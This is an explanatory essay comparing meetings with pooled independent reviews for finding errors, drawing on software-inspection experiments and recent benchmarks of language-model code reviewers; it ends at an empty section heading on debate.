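# Do AI critics find more errors by meeting than by pooling independent critiques?

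## Pooled critiques and meetings: the two methods compared

AI critics are language models asked to find errors in a piece of work, such as a program, a mathematical proof or a research report. Often another language model wrote the work. People depend on critics most when they cannot fully check the work themselves because it is too long or technical, or because there is too much of it. An error will then probably stay in the work if every critic misses it, or if one critic notices it but it is left out of the critics' final report.

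A single critic misses errors, so it makes sense to use several. They can work alone while a person or a program merges their lists, or they can read and answer one another's findings and then write a single report. The same models with the same instructions may do better one way than the other. Discussion might lead a critic to an error that nobody had noticed, but it might also persuade a critic to withdraw a correct finding.

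Software engineers faced the same choice with human critics, and from the 1990s they ran controlled experiments on it. Their results can suggest how AI critics will perform but can't prove it, because the two kinds of critic differ. Language models don't have to fit meetings around other commitments, and copies of one model may all miss an error that someone on a mixed team of engineers would catch.

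### Software inspection

In a software inspection, a small group of engineers checks a requirements document, design or piece of code for errors. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes three steps that many organisations use. Each critic first reads the document alone. The team next collects and discusses what its members found, usually at a meeting, and the author then repairs the errors.

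Meetings take a lot of time. A typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch needed roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more participants, and Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70. AI critics don't have the scheduling problem, but each one still has to read what the others wrote and respond to it. The same computing time could be used to run more critics or to have the existing ones read the work again.

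The classic form of the procedure comes from IBM, where Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), recommended a team of about four. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, leads it. The other members are the designer, the programmer who will write the code, and a tester. It runs like this:

1. The designer gives the team an overview.
2. Each member studies the documents alone, along with a ranked list of the kinds of error that recent inspections turned up.
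3. The team meets. A reader, usually the programmer, paraphrases the design aloud and covers every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others raise questions and pursue each one only until they recognise an error. The moderator notes it with its type and severity, and the reading goes on. Nobody hunts for solutions, and a session lasts two hours at most, because teams find fewer errors after that.
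4. The designer or programmer repairs the errors.
5. The moderator checks the repairs. If they touched more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan gave each step of an inspection one objective. The private reading was for "education", and the meeting was for finding errors. People sometimes spotted flagrant errors while preparing, but far fewer than at the meeting, where a good moderator should get "a synergistic effect larger than their number" out of the team. Synergy here means that people working together find errors that none of them would find separately. In a survey of developers on the 5ESS project, cited by Porter and colleagues, 79 percent named synergy as a major influence on how well inspections work.

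In *Active Design Reviews*, Parnas and Weiss (1985), who were redeveloping flight software for the US Navy's A-7E aircraft, objected to the conventional design review. In such a review, critics receive a mass of documents, sit through a tutorial from the design team and then hold a round-table discussion. Critics who feel intimidated, or who have only a vague idea of their task, can avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. Responsibility may also fall on the team as a whole, so that everyone skims everything and nobody examines any part closely. A large meeting also makes it hard to discuss any one issue in detail. Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl (2003), in *An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings*, similarly objected that usually only two people can interact at a time while the rest listen.

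As a remedy, Parnas and Weiss proposed having critics search alone, each with a questionnaire suited to their expertise. One question reads "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" A critic has to study the document to answer that, but could lazily say yes to "is there an assumption that justifies this?" The designers read the answers and then talk to the critics one at a time or in small groups, rather than holding a long discussion with everyone present.

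Neither work shows whether the meeting itself helps. Fagan reports that inspected code had 38 percent fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in a walk-through, a looser group review. But a walk-through is also a meeting, so the difference supports Fagan's stricter procedure rather than meetings in general. Parnas and Weiss wrote that they found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they gave no counts, and they changed the questions, the choice of critics and the size of the meetings all at once.

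The two camps were also close on team size. Fagan wanted four people in the room, and Parnas and Weiss wanted two to four. They differed mainly on when reviewers should search for errors, which affects any count of what a meeting achieves. If a moderator tells reviewers to use the private reading only to understand the document, most of the errors will surface at the meeting, largely because of that instruction. Grünbacher and colleagues think these opposite views of what a meeting is for help explain why later studies of meetings disagree so much.

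### Gains, losses and the right baseline

A *finding* is one reported error. It may be a true error or a *false alarm*, which is a finding that isn't an error. The *catch rate*, called recall in other fields, is the share of the true errors in the work that appear in a report. *Precision* is the share of a report's findings that are true errors.

The *pool* is the merged list of findings from critics who worked without seeing each other's findings. The inspection literature calls these critics a nominal group or nominal team because they are a team in name only. A *meeting* is any exchange in which critics see and respond to each other's findings before they make a joint report. This includes exchanges where AI critics take turns commenting on a shared list, since a meeting doesn't have to happen in person or in real time.

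A *meeting gain* is a true error in the joint report that no critic had found alone beforehand. A *meeting loss* is a true error that some critic had found alone but that is missing from the joint report. The *net meeting effect* is gains minus losses. A single session can produce both gains and losses. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) shows the records of a three-person team that inspected the specification of a water-level monitoring system. One member had found error 21 during the private reading, but the team left it out of its report. Nobody had found error 32 until the meeting.

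These definitions compare the joint report with the pool, rather than with the average or best critic, because merging the critics' separate lists requires no discussion. The merged list contains everything the best critic found plus any errors that only the others found. A joint report can therefore list more errors than any individual critic found and still list fewer than the pool. Comparing the report with the average critic mostly measures the benefit of having several critics, which the pool also provides.

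*Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compares what the members of 31 teams found in a requirements document before meeting with what each team reported afterward. The members' pooled findings were significantly better than the team reports for errors of every severity class. Because each team was compared with itself, differences in talent between teams cannot explain the result.

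The plain pool has weaknesses too. It keeps every false alarm, and somebody has to notice when two critics describe the same error in different words. Also, when a meeting follows a round of private reading, the critics have spent more time on the work than they had when the pool was made, so some of the gains may come from the extra time rather than the discussion. To test for this, an experimenter can give other critics a *second look*, which is another round of working alone. Comparing the meeting with the first-round pool shows whether the critics found more new errors in the meeting than they dropped, but the second look is the better baseline for judging whether the meeting was worth its time.

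### An example with ten errors

Suppose that a text contains ten errors, numbered 1 to 10, and that three critics read it separately and then meet.

| | True errors reported | Catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic A, alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Critic B, alone | 1, 2, 5 | 30% |
| Critic C, alone | 1, 6 | 20% |
| Pool | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Joint report after the meeting | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 50% |

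The joint report lists five errors, one fewer than the six in the pooled critiques. The meeting found error 7, which no critic had found alone, but left out errors 5 and 6. It still did better than the average critic, who found three errors, and the best critic, who found four.

A common way to describe such a meeting is by its gain rate, the proportion of errors that were new. Here one of the five errors in the joint report was new, a gain rate of 20 percent, which sounds like a good argument for meeting. It leaves out the losses. Let P be the number of true errors in the pool and M the number in the joint report. Write g for the share of the joint report that is new, and l for the share of the pool that the joint report lacks. The errors that appear in both lists number (1 − g) × M, and they also number (1 − l) × P. Setting these equal gives

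M / P = (1 − l) / (1 − g)

so the joint report beats the pool exactly when g is larger than l. In the example g is 1/5 and l is 2/6, and the ratio comes to 5/6. A gain rate of 20 percent is good news only if the meeting lost less than 20 percent of the pool.

Studies also divide the gains by different totals. One chart in the review by Porter and colleagues divides the new errors by all the errors recorded at the meeting, which gives 20 percent in the example. McCarthy and colleagues describe the gain rate as a share of the errors found during the whole inspection. If that includes errors that the meeting then lost, the total is seven and the rate is about 14 percent. Dividing by the ten errors actually in the text would give 10 percent. The first two rates are equal when a meeting loses no errors and differ more as losses grow. So we cannot tell from gain rates alone, such as the averages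 of about 5 percent and 33 percent that McCarthy and colleagues quote from two studies at AT&T, whether the meetings in either study found more errors than pooling did.

The net effect, M minus P, is easier to measure than a catch rate in one respect. It only requires someone who can tell which findings are true, while a catch rate requires the total number of errors. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, point out that nobody ever knows exactly how many errors a real piece of work contains. Fagan's catch rate of 82 percent for a program at the insurer Aetna uses as its total the errors known after testing and six months of use.

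The net effect ignores false alarms. Suppose the three critics had also raised four distinct false alarms and rejected three of them when they met. The pool would then hold ten findings with a precision of 60 percent, and the joint report six findings with a precision of 83 percent. A reader with little time might prefer the joint report, even though it contains one fewer true error. That benefit should be counted separately from the number of errors found.

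### Voting and debate

Two other uses of several models look similar. One is voting, where each model answers the same question and the majority answer wins. If three voters are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 78 percent of the time. Voting improves accuracy when several voters reach the same right answer, but a search for errors benefits when critics find different things, so a majority rule can discard many of the errors they find. In the example, it would keep only errors 1 and 2, the only ones that at least two critics found. Evidence that groups vote well is therefore weak evidence about how many errors they find.

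The other is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Debate succeeds if the judge decides correctly more often than without it. It can do this by making a known error easier for the judge to understand, even if neither side finds an error that a lone critic would have missed. Critics at a meeting could find several new errors and still write a report that its reader cannot follow.

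## What independent critics catch when their findings are pooled

The pool misses an error only if every critic misses it, so its catch rate depends on how good the critics are and how often they miss the same errors. Shared misses are easy to overlook because they can't be seen in any one critic's catch rate.

### The expected catch rate of a pool

Take a single error, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be each critic's chance of catching it. Critic 1 misses it with chance 1 − q₁. If the critics' luck on this error is independent, the chance that all N of them miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing, and the pool catches it with probability

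1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_N)

The pool's expected catch rate is the average of this quantity over all the errors in the work.

Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, use a simpler version in which a critic is equally likely to catch each error. Two critics who each catch 10 percent of the errors should together catch 19 percent, and four should catch 34 percent. If each catches 90 percent, two should catch 99 percent, leaving almost nothing for a third and fourth to find.

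In practice some errors are much harder to catch than others, and this greatly changes the share that pooled critics catch. In every row of the table below, three critics each catch 40 percent of the errors.

| How the critics' 40 percent is spread | Chance that all three miss an error | Pool's catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical critics, who catch exactly the same errors | 0 for the errors they know, 1 for the rest | 40% |
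| Half the errors easy (chance 0.7 each), half hard (0.1 each) | 0.027 if easy, 0.729 if hard | 62% |
| All errors equally hard (0.4 each), with independent misses | 0.216 | 78% |
| Three kinds of error; each critic is strong on one (0.9) and weak on the others (0.15) | 0.072 | 93% |

In the easy-and-hard case, the three critics find nearly all the easy errors, mostly more than once, but only 27 percent of the hard ones. When some errors are harder than others for all the critics, the pool always finds fewer than 78 percent of the errors. The last row shows that critics with different strengths can together find more than the 78 percent expected under independence, even though each is no better on average than the critics in the other rows.

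Another critic improves the pool only by catching errors that all the others missed. A second copy of the best critic may therefore add less than a weaker critic that catches different errors.

A 1992 experiment suggests how far real critics fall short of independence. As Boodoo and colleagues describe it, Schneider and colleagues had nine teams of three graduate students inspect the same material, and one moderator merged their reports and removed duplicates. The average team found 35 percent of the errors, and the merged list contained 78 percent. Nine independent teams, each with a 35 percent chance of finding any given error, would have found 98 percent, and three or four would have been enough to reach 78 percent. Each "critic" here was a team that had already met, but merging works the same way.

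### Effective group size

People often describe the cost of similarity among critics with a different formula, the effective group size:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two critics. It is 0 if knowing whether one critic caught an error doesn't help you predict whether the other did, and 1 if they always catch and miss the same errors. The formula comes from averaging. Suppose N people each estimate the same quantity with variance v. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates has variance v / N. If their errors have correlation r, the variance is v × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N, which is what you would get from a smaller number of uncorrelated people, N / (1 + (N − 1) × r). At r = 0.5, three critics count as 1.5 uncorrelated critics, and no number of critics counts as more than two.

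This is a sensible way to think about averages and vote counts, where extra members help by cancelling out one another's noise. It does not give the catch rate of a merged list. Suppose that a text contains 25 errors, that each of three critics catches ten of them, and that any two critics have seven in common. The correlation between any two critics is then 0.5. But the seven shared errors can be arranged in different ways:

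- All three critics catch the same seven errors, and each also catches three that nobody else does. The pool holds 16 errors, or 64 percent.
- All three catch four errors in common, and each pair shares three more. The pool holds 13 errors, or 52 percent.

The effective group size is 1.5 in both cases. Putting 1.5 critics with a 40 percent catch rate into the pool formula gives 54 percent, which is wrong both times. The pool's catch rate depends on how often all three critics miss the same error, and we can't work that out from the correlations between pairs.

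The limit on effective group size doesn't apply to pools either. In the easy-and-hard example, r is 0.375, so a group's effective size could never exceed 2.7, however many critics it had. Yet ten critics would catch 83 percent of the errors, and a hundred would catch nearly all of them, because each new critic has at least a 10 percent chance of catching any given error. The pool of errors found stops growing only when none of the critics can catch the errors that remain.

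### Giving human critics different jobs

If similar critics waste effort, one remedy is to make them search differently. Porter and Votta tested this in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, first with 48 graduate students and then with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Each team of three inspected two requirements documents, one for a water-level monitor (24 pages, 42 known errors) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known errors). The experimenters planted none of the errors. Team members read alone for up to two hours and then met.

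Each team used one of three reading methods. "Ad hoc" readers received only a list of the kinds of error that a requirements document can contain. Checklist readers all received the same detailed questions. Scenario readers each received a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of error: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

Professional teams with scenarios found 38 percent of the errors, while other professional teams found 21 percent. Student teams found 51 percent with scenarios and 35 percent without. These percentages come from the teams' joint reports, but meetings changed the totals by only a few percentage points on average, so most of the difference must have come from what people found while reading alone.

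Porter and Votta later applied the scenarios themselves and estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of the errors that the checklist covered. Each reader therefore had a much narrower job, and a large share of the document's possible errors was assigned to no one, yet the team still found more. Giving everyone the same checklist, which was standard practice in industry, did not help. Professionals with checklists found 17 percent of the errors in the water-level document and 15 percent in the cruise-control one, while ad hoc readers found 24 and 27 percent.

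Some or all of the improvement may have come from scenarios making people better readers, rather than from reduced overlap. Scenario readers caught more of the errors that their own procedure targeted and no fewer of the others, so their individual catch rates went up. Separating the two explanations would require teams whose three members all followed the same scenario, and the experiment had none. Teams that started with scenarios also used them for both documents, because Porter and Votta worried that people who had learned a scenario would keep using it. Those teams may have been more able to begin with, which would bias the comparison.

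In perspective-based reading, a related method, each person reads a document as someone who will later have to use it. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection*, tested it with 18 practitioners on two software designs drawn in UML, a standard diagram notation. Everyone read one design with a checklist and the other from the viewpoint of a designer, programmer or tester. Half started with the checklist and half with a perspective, which evens out the effect of practice. The experimenters then formed teams of three with one reader per perspective.

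Teams using perspectives found 58 percent of the errors, compared with 43 percent for teams using checklists. These figures mostly reflect pooling, because Laitenberger and colleagues left out errors that teams first found in their meetings, and meetings lost very few. Individual reading took 43 minutes per error with perspectives and 85 with checklists. But the 18 participants made only six teams, and again there were no teams in which all three people read from the same perspective. In an earlier study of C code with 60 professionals, Laitenberger and others traced the benefit to a higher chance of finding any particular error. That fits the idea that focused readers are better readers, regardless of what their colleagues focus on.

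Other attempts gave mixed results. Laitenberger and colleagues recount that two student replications of the scenario experiment did not find that scenarios helped. The experimenters thought the students lacked experience with the subject and had to learn too much at once. A meta-analysis of five scenario experiments found an overall effect in favour of scenarios, but its size varied widely. In another experiment, which built its scenarios around a system's inputs, outputs and files, students who read without any guidance found more errors on average, though differences in experience made the comparison less clear. I don't think these results show that giving people different jobs reliably helps, because the procedure has to suit the document and the reader has to be able to carry it out.

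### How many critics

Boodoo and colleagues asked how large a team should be when its members look for errors alone. They had 16 professionals use the same checklist to review an 18-page design for a shop's sales system. The design contained 19 planted errors. The researchers then formed every possible team on paper, including all 120 pairs, and counted how many different errors each team had found.

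Larger teams always found more errors, but the gains shrank with each added member, as the formula predicts. There is therefore no best team size unless the cost of missing an error also matters. When finding and fixing an error later costs five times as much as having one reader find it now, savings peaked at eight readers without a meeting and at five with a two-hour meeting, because meetings make each additional member more expensive.

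Earlier advice on team size ranged from two to twelve people, partly because the experiments were small. Boodoo and colleagues simulated an experiment with five teams of two and five teams of four, and found that a researcher would detect the real difference between the two sizes only 58 percent of the time. Comparing teams after a meeting can also hide a difference. Porter, Siy and colleagues found no loss from cutting code inspection teams from four people to two, but the larger teams may have found more errors while reading and then dropped more of them when they met.

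### Merging reviews by language models

Running another language model critic costs cents or a few dollars, so large pools are affordable. It is less obvious how much the critics differ. Two runs of the same model differ only by chance, though chance can matter a lot.

In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had requested necessary changes to half of the pull requests, 1.9 each on average, and the other half needed none. A model's catch rate is the share of those requested changes that its review mentions. Fewer than a third of the requested changes concern what the program does. The rest concern matters like structure, on which good reviewers can disagree, so catch rates are low partly because of how they are measured.

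One review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, caught 13.9 percent of the requested changes. Zeng and colleagues then generated ten separate reviews and had the same model merge them into one, which caught 30.4 percent. The merged review's precision works out to about 17 percent, almost the same as the single review's, so the share of false alarms barely changed.

The merged review more than doubled the catch rate, but ten independent reviews on equally hard errors would have caught 78 percent. The merged review did about as well as 2.4 independent ones. Some of the shortfall may come from the merging step, because the model that merged the reviews also had to discard suggestions it judged wrong and probably threw out some correct ones. A plain pool would have kept those, along with every false alarm.

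Overlap between reviews accounts for the rest of the shortfall. Zeng and colleagues stress how unstable the reviews are, because five runs of one model had only 27 requested changes in common, out of about 950 in the benchmark. But that is still far more than chance would produce. Even a model that caught 36 percent of the changes, the highest rate they report for any single review, would be expected to catch only about six of them in all five runs if the runs were independent and the changes equally hard. So a model's runs differ enough to make merging them useful, but they find the same easy errors far more often than independent critics would.

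Reviews from different models had 36 changes in common, but this count depends partly on how many changes each model catches, so it doesn't show that different models overlap more than repeated runs do. Merging reviews from different models and merging repeated runs of one model both improved F1, a score that combines precision and catch rate. Most of the benefit came from the first five reviews. Five merged reviews from Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 20.5 percent and cost less than a single review from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an F1 of 19.4 percent.

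A newer benchmark with much stronger models shows smaller gains. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. They counted a bug as caught if it appeared among a review's top five findings. About half of the bugs are ones that human reviewers had noticed before the change went into the program. The others surfaced only afterwards. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they compared several ways of spending more computing power:

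| Setup | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people found later | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by the same model, merged | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews by the same model, merged | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| Sub-agents that explore different directions | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |
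| One review, with a request for a fuller list | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

Three reviews by different models did no better than three by the same model. The mixed group was GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had similar individual catch rates, so a weak member didn't lower the group's result. The differences of about one percentage point are too small to show that mixing models is worse, but they don't support the common advice to mix them.

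In the last row, one critic asked for a fuller list caught as many bugs as five merged reviews, at about a sixth of the cost. The standard prompt asks for only important findings, and a single review contained around three. When an agent merged three of these reviews, the merged list still had only three to five findings. Evidently, a single critic had already noticed much of what a pool could have added but left it out, or would have noticed it if asked for more. Anyone comparing a pool with a single critic or a meeting should first make sure that the critics are reporting everything they find. Asking for more did not improve the top five findings from Claude Opus 5, which already listed about six per review.

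A pool of any size would miss some errors. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both described it as working as intended. More generally, models were much better at catching bugs visible in the changed lines than bugs that depend on the rest of the project or on how the program behaves when it runs. These are hard errors, as in the easy-and-hard example, and they are hard for all the models at once.

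### Pooling people and agents

Adding people is a more promising way to bring in different strengths. On the same benchmark, Yang and colleagues report catch rates of 50 percent for humans alone, 71.9 percent for the best agent (which used Claude Opus 5), and 82.1 percent for both together.

The human figure reflects how Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, not how good human reviewers are. They took about half of the bugs from review comments and half from later repairs, so by definition human reviewers had caught the first half and missed the second. The agent caught 64.2 percent of the bugs that reviewers had missed, so the pool contains the humans' half plus 64.2 percent of the rest, or 50 + 32.1 = 82.1 percent. If 80 percent of the bugs had come from review comments, the same agent would have brought the pool to about 93 percent. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has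 found yet, so all of these rates are probably too high.

The agent's results on the two halves are more informative because they don't depend on the mix. It caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed. So humans and agents have a mild tendency to miss the same bugs. If their misses had been independent, the pool would have caught 86 percent of the bugs instead of 82.1 percent.

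Yang and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for other features of the bugs and the code, human reviewers were better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents did better on severe bugs and on reliability. This is closer to the last row of the table of three critics, where pooling helps more because the critics have different strengths, than any result from merging several models. But human attention is the scarce resource here, and the agents' catch rates fell by up to 25.5 percentage points on two large private code bases, where people's knowledge of the project would matter most.

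### Do role prompts create different critics?

A simple way to seek diversity is to run one model several times and tell each copy to act as a different specialist, such as a security or performance expert. This looks similar to scenario-based reading by human reviewers.

In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, Rajan (2025) tested four specialist critics on 29 code samples. Single specialists judged 32.8 percent of the samples correctly on average, and the full team judged 72.4 percent correctly. The average was an especially misleading baseline because the specialists differed so much. The correctness specialist scored 75.9 percent alone, while security scored 20.7 percent and performance and style scored 17.2 percent each. The full team got one more sample wrong than the correctness specialist, and the best pair, correctness and performance, got only one more right.

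Rajan also took the low correlations between the specialists' scores, from 0.05 to 0.25, as evidence that they detect different bugs. This is weak evidence, because a critic that flagged code at random would also be uncorrelated with the others and would contribute nothing. The specialists were mostly fixed rules, such as searches for risky commands and counts of nested loops, rather than a language model prompted to take four roles, so the study doesn't show what role prompts can do.

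Zeng and colleagues tested CR-Agent, a tool that gives language models separate roles. One agent looks for formatting errors and the other for functional errors, and they discuss their findings before reporting. Averaged over three models, CR-Agent caught 18.1 percent of the requested changes, while a single plain prompt to the same models caught 20.4 percent. Nobody pooled the two agents' findings without the discussion, so it isn't clear whether the roles or the discussion caused the lower catch rate.

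In Yang and colleagues' study, a coordinating agent studied the code change, chose directions to explore and sent out sub-agents as needed. This lowered the catch rate by 3.7 points on bugs that human reviewers had caught, but raised it by 6 points on bugs they had missed. A direction chosen for a particular piece of code resembles a scenario more than a job title does. The scenarios for human readers gave them a procedure rather than telling them to be experts in data types. Following it led them to parts of the document they might otherwise have skimmed. A role prompt gives the model a topic, and the model may well read the code as it would have anyway.

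Changing a critic's model has a much larger effect on how many errors it finds than assigning it a direction. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), six AI verifiers tried to break the same 88 rewritten programs by supplying a test that the original program passes and the rewritten one fails. The two verifiers that used Claude Opus had success rates only 2.3 points apart, even though one had an assigned direction, the other could look anywhere, and their reasoning effort settings differed. Switching to another model moved the rate by about 30 points. These rates measure each critic's strength but not how much their findings overlap, since two critics with equal rates could be breaking different programs.

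On the same benchmark, verifiers showed little sign overall of overlooking errors typical of their own model family. They broke 33.9 percent of the programs written by a model from their own family and 34.3 percent of the others. The Opus verifiers broke fewer of the programs written by Opus, 40.8 percent against 65.0 percent. But the four verifiers based on other models also broke fewer of them, 17.1 percent against 29.1 percent, so the more likely explanation is that Opus had left fewer errors to find.

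## New errors found in meetings: discussion or a second look

Human teams do find new errors at meetings, but they might have found many of the same errors with a second look.

### Why gain rates range from 5 to 33 percent

In *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?* (1993), Votta counted the errors that first came up at the meeting in design inspections at AT&T. McCarthy and colleagues report that these averaged about 5 percent of all the errors found. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections at AT&T, using much the same measure, the average was 33 percent. Many of those meetings found no new errors, while in others up to 80 percent of the errors were new. In the final report on the code inspections, Porter and colleagues put the average at 30 percent over 130 meetings. They also cite an average of 25 percent from the software engineer Watts Humphrey.

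Much of this variation may come from what people do before they meet. McCarthy and colleagues noticed that gain rates were high when certain developers were on the team. Conversations with developers suggested that this was because they prepared differently. Some searched for errors beforehand and used the meeting mainly to tell the author what they had found. Others read the code beforehand only to get to know it and searched for errors at the meeting, as Fagan had recommended.

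Suppose a team finds six errors in total. The gain rate is 17 percent if its members find five alone and one at the meeting, and 83 percent if they find one alone and five at the meeting. The final report lists the same six errors either way, but the meeting looks five times as productive in the second case. Meetings of AI critics could look more productive for the same reason if the first prompt tells the critics to study a program for a later discussion rather than to list every error in it.

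A new error found at a meeting may not come from the discussion, even when people have searched properly beforehand. Harvey Siy, a doctoral student who joined the AT&T development team as an observer, attended nearly all the code inspection meetings and took notes. For 40 percent of the inspections, the researchers could use his notes to check whether each new error came up during or immediately after a group discussion. Only 30 percent of the new errors did. If the same was true of the other inspections, visible discussion accounted for roughly one in ten of the errors the teams recorded.

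That estimate is rough, because a remark early in a meeting can help someone recognise an error much later, and someone can also notice an error by coincidence while others are talking. People would not necessarily have found the other 70 percent of the gains by themselves, since hearing a colleague paraphrase the code is different from reading it again. Porter and colleagues provide another hint, which is that the gain rate was about the same with two reviewers as with four. One might expect a larger group to spark more ideas, although it also leaves fewer errors to find at the meeting.

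### An experiment that replaced the meeting with more reading

McCarthy and colleagues compared meetings with a second look at the University of Maryland in 1995. They recruited 21 graduate students, more than half of whom had worked in industry for at least two years. The students formed seven teams of three and practised on the specification of an elevator system. They then inspected the water-level and cruise-control documents from the earlier scenario experiment. Every inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours each, and teams used one of three methods:

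- **Read, then meet.** Members read the document alone to understand it, and could not record errors or take notes. They then searched for errors together.
- **Search, then meet.** Members searched alone and wrote down what they found. At the meeting, they collected these findings and looked for more.
- **Search twice.** Members searched alone, and later searched alone again. The experimenters merged all their lists.

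Each team was to use two of the methods, one for each document. One team dropped out after its first inspection because a member fell ill, which left 13 inspections. Teams that searched twice found 46 percent of the known errors on average. Those that searched and then met found 23 percent, and those that read and then met found 19 percent.

These averages exaggerate some of the differences because the methods weren't spread evenly across the documents. Teams generally found a smaller share of the errors in the cruise-control document. Four of the five read-then-meet inspections used that document, while four of the five search-twice inspections used the water-level document.

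| Method | Water-level document | Cruise-control document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read, then meet | 38% (1 inspection) | 15% (4 inspections) |
| Search, then meet | 29% (1 inspection) | 23% (2 inspections) |
| Search twice | 47% (4 inspections) | 42% (1 inspection) |

If both documents get equal weight, the catch rates are about 45 percent for searching twice, 26 percent for searching and then meeting, and 27 percent for reading and then meeting. The difference between the two kinds of meeting nearly disappears, but the catch rate for searching twice is still 18 or 19 percentage points higher.

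Half of the cells in the table contain a single inspection, so one unusually good team could skew the comparison. The team that caught 42 percent of the cruise-control errors by searching twice may have been unusually good, since it also had the best result of any team that met, 38 percent on the water-level document. But it did better when it searched twice than when it met, even though the cruise-control document was harder.

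The read-then-meet method was also stricter than an ordinary inspection, where people can write down any error they notice while preparing. Its members had only one phase to search, while people who searched twice had two. The fairest test of discussion is therefore to compare searching twice with searching and then meeting, because the first phase was identical in both.

If discussion adds less than a second look, these two groups should find similar numbers of errors in the first phase, and the group that doesn't meet should find more in the second. McCarthy and colleagues saw roughly that pattern for the water-level document, though they say only that second-phase rates "may be higher" without a meeting. The cruise-control results were inconclusive. Errors lost at meetings can't explain the difference in the final reports, since teams that had searched beforehand lost only about 5 percent.

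The team that searched the cruise-control document twice found new errors the second time without any discussion. Its three members found four, one and three errors in the first search, and one, four and three in the second. Across both searches they found 11 different errors, at most eight of them in the first. So at least three of the 11, or 27 percent, were new in the second search. This is only one team, but the proportion is close to the gain rate at the AT&T code meetings.

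### Errors that only a meeting might reveal

Meetings could still be worthwhile if they found errors that people working alone almost never catch. McCarthy and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing how often teams caught each error with and without a meeting. Teams caught nine of the 42 errors in the water-level document more often with a meeting, and three of the 26 in the cruise-control document.

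Chance alone would produce some differences like these, since only two teams had met about the water-level document and only one had searched the cruise-control document twice. To see how large a difference had to be to be detected, McCarthy and colleagues simulated comparisons with 25 inspections per method, many more than they had run. Even then, a group of meeting-dependent errors was detectable only if meetings caught them about one and a half times as often as solitary searching did. The experiment therefore did not show whether some errors require a meeting to find.

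The Maryland group ran the experiment again in autumn 1996 with 27 professional developers. Summarising both runs in *What Makes Inspections Work?* (1997), Porter and Votta report that inspections without meetings found more errors and that the two methods with meetings did about equally well. People who searched twice found more errors than people who searched and then met because they found more new ones in the second phase; the first phase showed no significant difference. The students' results had only hinted at this pattern, which is the best evidence in these experiments that meeting gains come largely from having another look.

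The larger body of data also gave little support to the idea that meetings are especially good at finding certain errors. According to the slides of *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), inspections with meetings caught five of 42 errors more often than inspections without meetings, and only one of the differences was statistically significant. With 42 comparisons, one significant difference could easily be due to chance. The slides also report that searching twice produced the most false alarms.

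### A second experiment and a joint reanalysis

Philip Johnson and Danu Tjahjono had separately tested meetings at the University of Hawaii, with 24 groups of three people who reviewed software through a shared computer system. In *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998), they report that the groups that met did not find significantly more errors than those that didn't, and that meeting took significantly more effort. But meetings were significantly better at reducing false alarms, and the participants preferred them.

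An experiment with 24 groups could miss a modest difference, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good. But the Hawaii groups without a meeting used less effort and found a similar number of errors. In Maryland, teams had the same time limits with or without a meeting, and those without one found more errors. Meetings didn't look like the more efficient way to find errors in either experiment.

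In *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997), Porter and Johnson reanalysed the data from the two experiments in a common framework. They found many close similarities, which strengthened each experiment's conclusions, and some differences they thought worth further study. An article in *Communications of the ACM* quotes their conclusion that meetings were "neither more effective nor less effective" than a collection of individuals. This is more cautious than the Maryland result alone, which favoured individuals. In both experiments, meetings had no advantage in the number of errors found, but they did remove false alarms.

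Results from industry are broader but harder to interpret. *A Family of Empirical Studies* cites a case study of 3,000 inspections in which those without meetings were as effective as those with them. The same researchers worked with Lucent on HyperCode, a web-based inspection tool for developers in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspections with HyperCode took about 25 percent less calendar time, and Porter and Votta saw no apparent drop in effectiveness in the early results.

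HyperCode dropped the scheduled meeting but showed each reviewer's findings to the others almost immediately, so reviewers could build on one another's findings or skip places that somebody had already covered. The early results suggest that a team can do without a real-time conversation, but they don't show that critics do just as well when they can't see one another's work.

### Debate and self-correction among language models

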